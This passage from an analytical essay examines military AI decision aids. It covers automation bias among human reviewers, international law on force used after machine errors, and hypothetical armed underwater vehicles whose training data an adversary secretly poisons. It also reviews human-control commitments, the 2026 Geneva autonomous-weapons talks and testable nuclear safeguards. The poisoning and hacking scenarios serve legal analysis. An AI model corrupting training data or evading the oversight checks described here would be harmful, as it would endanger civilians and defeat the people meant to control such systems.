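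Competence means knowing how the machine fails and being able to do the task without it. Participants who are right about half the time in practice have little basis for overruling the machine. An officer who has spent two years approving a program's labels may slowly lose the ability to identify aircraft without help, so a yearly test without the program would be a sensible precaution.

The experiments tested authority to refuse less than any other condition, because no participant answered to a superior. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* points out that commanders who trust their own judgement and are wrong may look negligent, while those who follow the AI can say they used the most advanced tool available. A commander who is 60% sure that the machine is wrong may therefore still follow it. Armed forces could reduce this pressure by requiring the same written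 reasons for an approval as for a refusal, and by making refusal the default when time runs out. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends putting responsible AI officers in military units to record system flaws and user mistakes. Hesitant reviewers could also report their doubts to these officers.

The share of recommendations that reviewers reject is a poor measure of how well they catch errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A careless reviewer who rejects every twentieth one without reading it removes about five of the errors. A careful reviewer who rejects 80 wrong recommendations and 20 right ones removes 80. Yet their rejection rates, 5% and 10%, look much alike. Testers could tell the two apart by planting 20 recommendations known to be wrong in an exercise and counting how many each reviewer catches. If a reviewer caught 16, their true catch rate could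 plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, so one exercise gives only a rough estimate. Repeating the exercise with tired reviewers, a short deadline and a commander demanding more targets would give a much better idea of how reviewers are likely to perform in a war.

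## Law and rules on mistaken force and human judgement

If a state uses force because of an undetected machine error, two bodies of international law apply. One governs whether a state may use force against another state. The other, international humanitarian law, governs whom and what armed forces may attack once fighting has begun. Neither has a special rule for software errors.

### When a state may use force

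Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) counts a use of force as an armed attack only if its scale and effects are serious. The United States disagrees and treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack.

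A state may defend itself against an attack that is under way. Many lawyers also accept force against an imminent attack, though others dispute this. An attack that is merely possible gives no right to use force. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, counts an attack as imminent only if it is unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else. The classic wording, from an American letter of 1841 about the British attack on the steamboat Caroline, is that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

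The response must also be necessary and proportionate. It is necessary if no peaceful alternative is reasonably available. The state need not have tried the alternatives, as long as it could reasonably expect them to fail. To judge proportionality, some lawyers compare the size of the response with the size of the attack, but most ask whether the response went further than stopping the attack required. In 1988 a mine damaged an American warship, killing nobody, and the United States then destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft. The ICJ found in 2003 that this was disproportionate.

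Suppose a coastal radar shows three missile boats half an hour away and closing. If they ignore every call and nothing else will stop them, sinking them may be necessary and proportionate, but bombing the other country's ministries would not be. A skewed assessment can make any of these judgements wrong. The boats may be fishing boats, in which case there is no attack. They may be four hours away, which leaves time to telephone their government. Or the software may have reported thirty boats instead of three, making a much larger response look proportionate.

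### The separate rules on targets

Once fighting has begun, armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions, and avoid attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. This last rule shares the name "proportionality" with a rule of self-defence, but it applies to each attack, while the self-defence rule applies to the response as a whole. A state acting in lawful self-defence can therefore still carry out an unlawful strike, and an aggressor can bomb a barracks without breaking the rules on targets.

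The usual test for a mistaken strike is whether a reasonable commander with the same information would have made the same decision. An honest and reasonable mistake is probably not a violation if the attacker took feasible precautions. The commanders who reportedly waived warnings about old records before the strike in Minab could find this test hard to meet, because it was presumably feasible to check a fixed building against a recent image. Roscini suggests that AI could raise the standard of care in self-defence, since a state must use all the information reasonably available to it and AI makes more available. By the same reasoning, a commander who has a tool for comparing old and new images but doesn't use it would have a weaker excuse for a mistaken strike than a commander without the tool.

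*Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* argues that the difficulty in holding states responsible for AI-enabled strikes comes from older gaps in the law on mistakes rather than from AI. On this view, the state remains responsible because a commander has to authorise the weapon's use. The argument fits Minab well, where people left an outdated label in place, but fits less well when a commander authorises a system whose errors nobody could have foreseen. The article treats weapons that can rewrite their own rules of operation as a separate problem.

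Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires its parties to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. States have not agreed on a standard for passing, so a target-recognition program that is right in 80% of tests might pass one state's review and fail another's. It is less settled whether the duty covers software that only recommends targets than whether it covers a missile.

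### Does a wrong warning make the force unlawful?

Lawyers have written little about whether a state acts unlawfully if it fires at a supposed attacker after a warning system falsely reports an attack. There are at least three possible standards for judging this.

Under **strict liability**, a state that uses force in mistaken self-defence has broken the law however careful it was, because Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs" and none has occurred. The ICJ's statement that the necessity of self-defence is "strict and objective" supports this reading. The rule protects the victim, who does not have to prove anything about another state's secret software. It is harsh on a government that had excellent evidence of incoming missiles, and it is unlikely to restrain leaders who believe they have minutes to live. It could still influence them years earlier, when they decide whether to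 deploy the system.

**Honest and reasonable mistake.** On this view, a state that uses force by mistake has not broken the law if it sincerely believed that it was under attack and the belief was reasonable given the information it had at the time. A negligent or reckless state fails this test. The view has some support in practice. After Flight 655, the United States suggested that such a mistake might not make it legally responsible, and Britain, France, Japan and several others seemed to agree. The main objection is that the victim suffers the harm, while the attacker holds nearly all the evidence about whether the mistake was reasonable. Placing the burden of proof on the attacker would help if the attacker were willing to open its software and test records to outsiders.

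An **abundance of caution** approach would require a state to do more than most states would think reasonable today before letting AI take part in a decision to use force. The state would need very high confidence in the system's performance, and would have to hire friendly hackers to attack it and test it against a simulated opponent. Supporters would either make these checks part of the test of reasonableness or adopt them as a separate, higher standard. No state is known to have accepted such a standard, and "very high confidence" is vague.

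Writers also disagree about whether a state can breach Article 2(4) unintentionally. Most think the state must have intended to use force, usually against the state that it hit. Buchan argues that neither intention nor negligence is needed. His main precedent is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which resulted from an outdated map. China told the Security Council that NATO had to take responsibility "whether deliberate or not", and Russia said that the bombing violated the Charter. But neither expressly cited the ban on force, and diplomats protesting in anger do not word their statements to settle legal doctrine, so the precedent is weak evidence for either side.

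Buchan's practical argument is stronger. If intention were required, a state could escape the ban whenever its drone misidentified a target or a defensive program malfunctioned and attacked a neighbour's networks. Victims would also have to prove what a secretive government intended. Buchan limits the rule by requiring that the state caused the harm. Australia and New Zealand, in their statements on cyber operations, consider effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", which reintroduces a small element of fault. Buchan's rule still differs from a negligence standard, because a state that foresaw a small risk and took every precaution would be responsible if the harm occurred anyway.

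He also excludes trivial harm and does not count an armed system's mere entry into another country as a use of force. On this view, a spoofed drone coming down in an empty field in Latvia does not breach the ban, but one setting fire to an oil depot might.

### A flawed system and a poisoned one

Two hypothetical cases from the legal literature show how much the choice of standard matters. In the first, State A keeps armed underwater vehicles at sea indefinitely to fire at the source of any attack. The vehicles have passed the military's normal tests. Two of State B's warships pass lawfully through A's territorial sea, and the vehicles misclassify this as an imminent attack and sink both ships. The cause might be poor training data, inadequate tests or a setting that made the vehicles too sensitive to threats, and A's engineers may never find out which.

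In the second case, B secretly corrupts the data used to train A's vehicles so that they detect threats where there are none. B knows that the vehicles may fire at something harmless. The vehicles mistake a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers, registered in neighbouring State C, for a warship about to attack, and they fire at the ship and at a naval operations centre in C. In a variation, B instead hacks the vehicles after A has finished testing them.

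| Has A acted unlawfully? | Strict liability | Honest and reasonable mistake | Abundance of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed system | Yes | Not if A can show that its training and testing were reasonable | Probably, because tougher tests should have exposed the fault |
| Data poisoned before A's tests | Yes, unless another excuse applies | Probably, if reasonable security or testing would have revealed it | Very probably |
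| Vehicles hacked after A's tests | Yes, unless another excuse applies | Perhaps not, if A's security was reasonable | Probably, unless security was excellent and the hack unforeseeable |

The other excuse is *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it impossible for a state to meet its obligation. A state cannot use this excuse if it helped to cause the event or accepted the risk. A would struggle to claim that the hack was unforeseen, because everyone who builds such systems knows that opponents will try to corrupt them.

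B has probably broken the law too. Few lawyers would call the poisoning itself a use of force, but if B could foresee that it would lead to missile fire, there is a good argument that B caused an unlawful use of force against C. Otherwise, B has probably breached the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. In the first few hours, though, C's reaction matters more than B's liability. C has lost a ship and part of a naval base, and may want to hit back. If C believes A's explanation, it no longer needs to use force to protect itself, so a counterattack would be unlawful. A therefore has to contact C at once, and may have to share its technical records.

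The flawed system also shows why a high accuracy figure would not satisfy a strict standard. Suppose 5,000 foreign ships a year pass within range and the vehicles judge 99.9% of them correctly. They would attack five innocent ships a year. To keep wrongful attacks below one a century, the error rate would have to be under 1 in 500,000. Demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million simulated passages without a single mistake. A state that took an abundance of caution seriously might decide not to deploy the vehicles with permission to fire.

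The same standards would presumably apply if the software only advised and a person fired. A would have to justify both the software and the person's reliance on it. In the earlier example of a fused missile warning, the display showed a 99% chance of attack while the radar detected nothing. A leader who fired on the 99% alone might have been sincere, but the mistake would be much harder to call reasonable if the radar reading was available and nobody looked at it. Once a system has made one such error, a reasonable state would switch it off and test it again, so A should not be able to use the same excuse again.

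### Could better prediction change what counts as imminent?

In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard would let embodied AI (AI that controls a physical machine) authorise force against a grave threat that is not yet imminent. They call this position "highly provocative".

They argue that the present law is defective because a state that has to wait until it suffers losses may end up retaliating instead of defending itself. The necessity test stands in the way of acting earlier, since it requires force to be a last resort. In their example, a machine in 2021 predicts an attack in 2029, and force can hardly be a last resort with eight years to go. They propose applying the test to the situation in 2029 instead. The machine would have worked through every move, like a chess program, and found that all the alternatives fail. It would also have to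 calculate the aftermath, and could act only if acting sooner was likely to do less harm.

Much of their case concerns propaganda and other attempts to influence a rival's population, which they say states already use against distant threats. That analogy supports early influence campaigns better than a missile strike, because the ban on force does not cover most propaganda.

Roscini replies that they treat a probability as a certainty. Unlike chess, a political crisis has no fixed rules and is not limited to two players. There is also very little data to learn from. American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, but there have been far fewer armed attacks between states since 1945 than criminal cases, and their circumstances differ enormously. If a program predicted each quarter's main developments correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent,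 it would get all 32 quarters of an eight-year forecast right only about 19% of the time. This calculation somewhat overstates the difficulty of predicting a war, because several paths could lead to the same one.

His best objection would hold even if the forecast were perfect. The more warning a state has, the more time it has for negotiation, sanctions, alliances or stronger defences. Good prediction therefore makes early force less necessary. Grimal and Pollard can answer that the machine's analysis already covers those options and rules them out. But that answer depends on its forecast that eight years of diplomacy will fail, which is harder to test than the forecast of the attack.

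Katie Johnston takes nearly the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), a volume of the journal International Law Studies. She argues that AI, even when fully autonomous, has no significant consequences for the law on resorting to force. Whether something is an armed attack depends on its scale and effects, not on whether a person or a program made the decision or whether either was mistaken. She accepts that lawyers will have to consider what imminence means for AI, as they do for any new weapon, but she would leave most new problems to other rules, such as those on when an act counts as a state's own.

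This has the advantage that states cannot use a new technology as a reason to loosen old limits. But if intention is irrelevant, a malfunction that sinks two warships may be an armed attack, and the victim may have a right to respond with force. The requirement of necessity should prevent a forceful response if the first state quickly explains the error and switches the system off. Even if the law stays the same, though, there can be much less time to apply it. As in the encounter between two underwater fleets, the shooting may be over before anyone can explain anything.

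Roscini takes a third position, on what a machine would have to report. He doubts that a warning of a "90 percent likelihood" of attack would be enough, and says that the system should at least give the grounds for its conclusion. He also doubts that programmers can turn ideas such as "reasonably available" or "excessive" into code. The likelihood of attack also leaves out whether something short of force could prevent it. Suppose that in two crises the chance of attack is 90% if the threatened state does nothing. In one, a telephone call between leaders would cut it to 10%, and in the other nothing short of force would change it. Both crises would get the same score, although force could be necessary only in the second.

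Human leaders also act on probabilities, usually vaguer ones than a program's. A minister who says an attack is "almost certain" is giving an estimate without a number, and it may be no better founded. A program could also estimate how well each alternative would work. These points seem to support using such estimates as evidence, provided that people can see what they are based on, but someone still has to decide how much risk a state must accept before it may kill people in another country. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) discusses a similar problem in just-war theory, whose requirement of a reasonable prospect of success also looks like something a computer could calculate.

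### Rules on human judgement

States' commitments on human judgement cover different decisions. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military uses of these technologies much more broadly, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomy in weapons. The ICRC wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.

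| Text | Binding? | What it covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, 2024 | No | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No | Military AI, including decision aids | Testing, trained users, safeguards against automation bias, a way to switch systems off |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Within the Pentagon | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force |
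| ICRC position | A proposal for binding law | Autonomous weapons | Bans on unpredictable weapons and those that target people; limits on the rest |

The American directive does not require a person to approve every attack. It allows, under conditions, autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Roscini cites the directive's requirement that the technology and data be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Applied strictly, this requirement would rule out much of current machine learning, so its effect depends heavily on how much explanation counts as enough.

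The Political Declaration is the only one of these texts that clearly covers decision aids. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve AI systems to understand the systems' limits and resist automation bias, which is close to what the experiments on reviewers suggest is needed. But it provides for no inspections or penalties, and a state can endorse it without publishing any test results. Its first version, from February 2023, also called for human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. The version that other states endorsed that November left that sentence out. The word "informing" would have covered early warning, which the US-China statement does not mention.

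### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

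Before the conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not settled its legal nature, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Some delegations then objected to a mandate to "negotiate", and the conference chose "develop" instead. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to a Swiss broadcaster cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

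Support for binding rules is wide but not universal. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count halfway through the conference. The ICRC cites the 163 states that backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The ICRC says the resolution called on states to negotiate "an instrument", so the two figures may not measure support for the same thing.

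Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

Both reactions are fair. After more than a decade of discussion, the experts now have a deadline for producing a text. But whether it will lead to a binding protocol is undecided, and this may affect what they write. A government that fears a binding protocol has a reason to weaken the wording in advance, even if it could accept strong language in a voluntary text at little risk. Under the consensus rule, a single state could also block a binding protocol in two years' time.

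### Warnings and recommendations

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not have changed most of the cases described so far, because people fired the missiles in 1988 and 2003 and approved the strikes in Gaza and Minab. The false report about the Chinese ship came from a chatbot, which is not a weapon. General humanitarian law applied to all the attacks, but a specific rule against machines choosing targets on their own would not have changed the warnings and recommendations.

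Such a treaty could even increase reliance on decision aids. An army that may not let a program attack people without approval could comply by adding an "approve" button, and very little would change if an officer pressed it every 20 seconds. Roscini quotes Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), who argued in 2025 that the line between decision aids and autonomous weapons is not always clear, because what a system does can depend as much on its settings, the rules of engagement and the command above it as on its design. A decision aid can in effect become an autonomous weapon if its operator passively approves whatever it recommends.

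States could respond by writing the Geneva instrument to cover systems according to how armed forces use them. A target-nomination program would then fall under the rules whenever its reviewers lacked the time or information to judge its output. This would close the loophole in principle, but the same software could become unlawful when a commander doubles the quota. Outsiders would need records of actual reviews to determine whether a use was lawful, and armed forces keep those records secret. The approach would also give governments that already dislike the negotiations another reason to resist them.

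Separate rules for decision aids would probably be easier to agree on, at least nationally. They could require the conditions for a useful review, such as enough time and access to the original evidence, and make units record what the software recommended and why a person accepted it. Such rules could cover missile warnings and intelligence reports as well as targets. But governments would mostly be checking themselves, and a commander in a hurry can shorten a review period that only the commander's own ministry enforces. The records would still help to show, after a mistaken strike, whether the mistake was reasonable.

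### Making nuclear human control testable

The US-China statement has the same gap, with much higher stakes. If software shows a president that an attack is 99% certain and that there are five minutes left, a human still makes the decision, so both governments have complied with the statement. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn this broad political principle into operational safeguards.

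A safeguard is testable if an inspector could find that a command post had failed it. A requirement that a human decides is hard to fail. An inspector could more easily test whether officers see the satellite and radar readings separately before any combined score, by looking at the screens. An inspector could also check the software and written procedures for a rule of dual phenomenology, which requires two different types of sensor to confirm a warning. Fail-safe reviews could include both checks.

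Human performance is harder to measure, but it can be done. Suppose a state wants 95% confidence that its crews reject at least 90% of false warnings produced by faulty software. If the crews reject every false warning, 29 independent trials are enough, since crews with a true rejection rate of only 90% would do that less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If they accept one, the state needs 46 trials. The exercises would also have to include simulated real attacks, because a crew that dismissed every warning would pass a test using only false warnings but miss every real attack.

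The United States and China are unlikely to show each other their trial results, which would reveal how to deceive their crews. They could more easily agree on the method, such as how many trials to run each year and which faults to simulate, and each could declare that it had run them. Neither could verify the other's declaration, but the declarations would still commit both governments to something more definite than human control. Officials on each side could also cite them when a planner proposed removing a slow human check.
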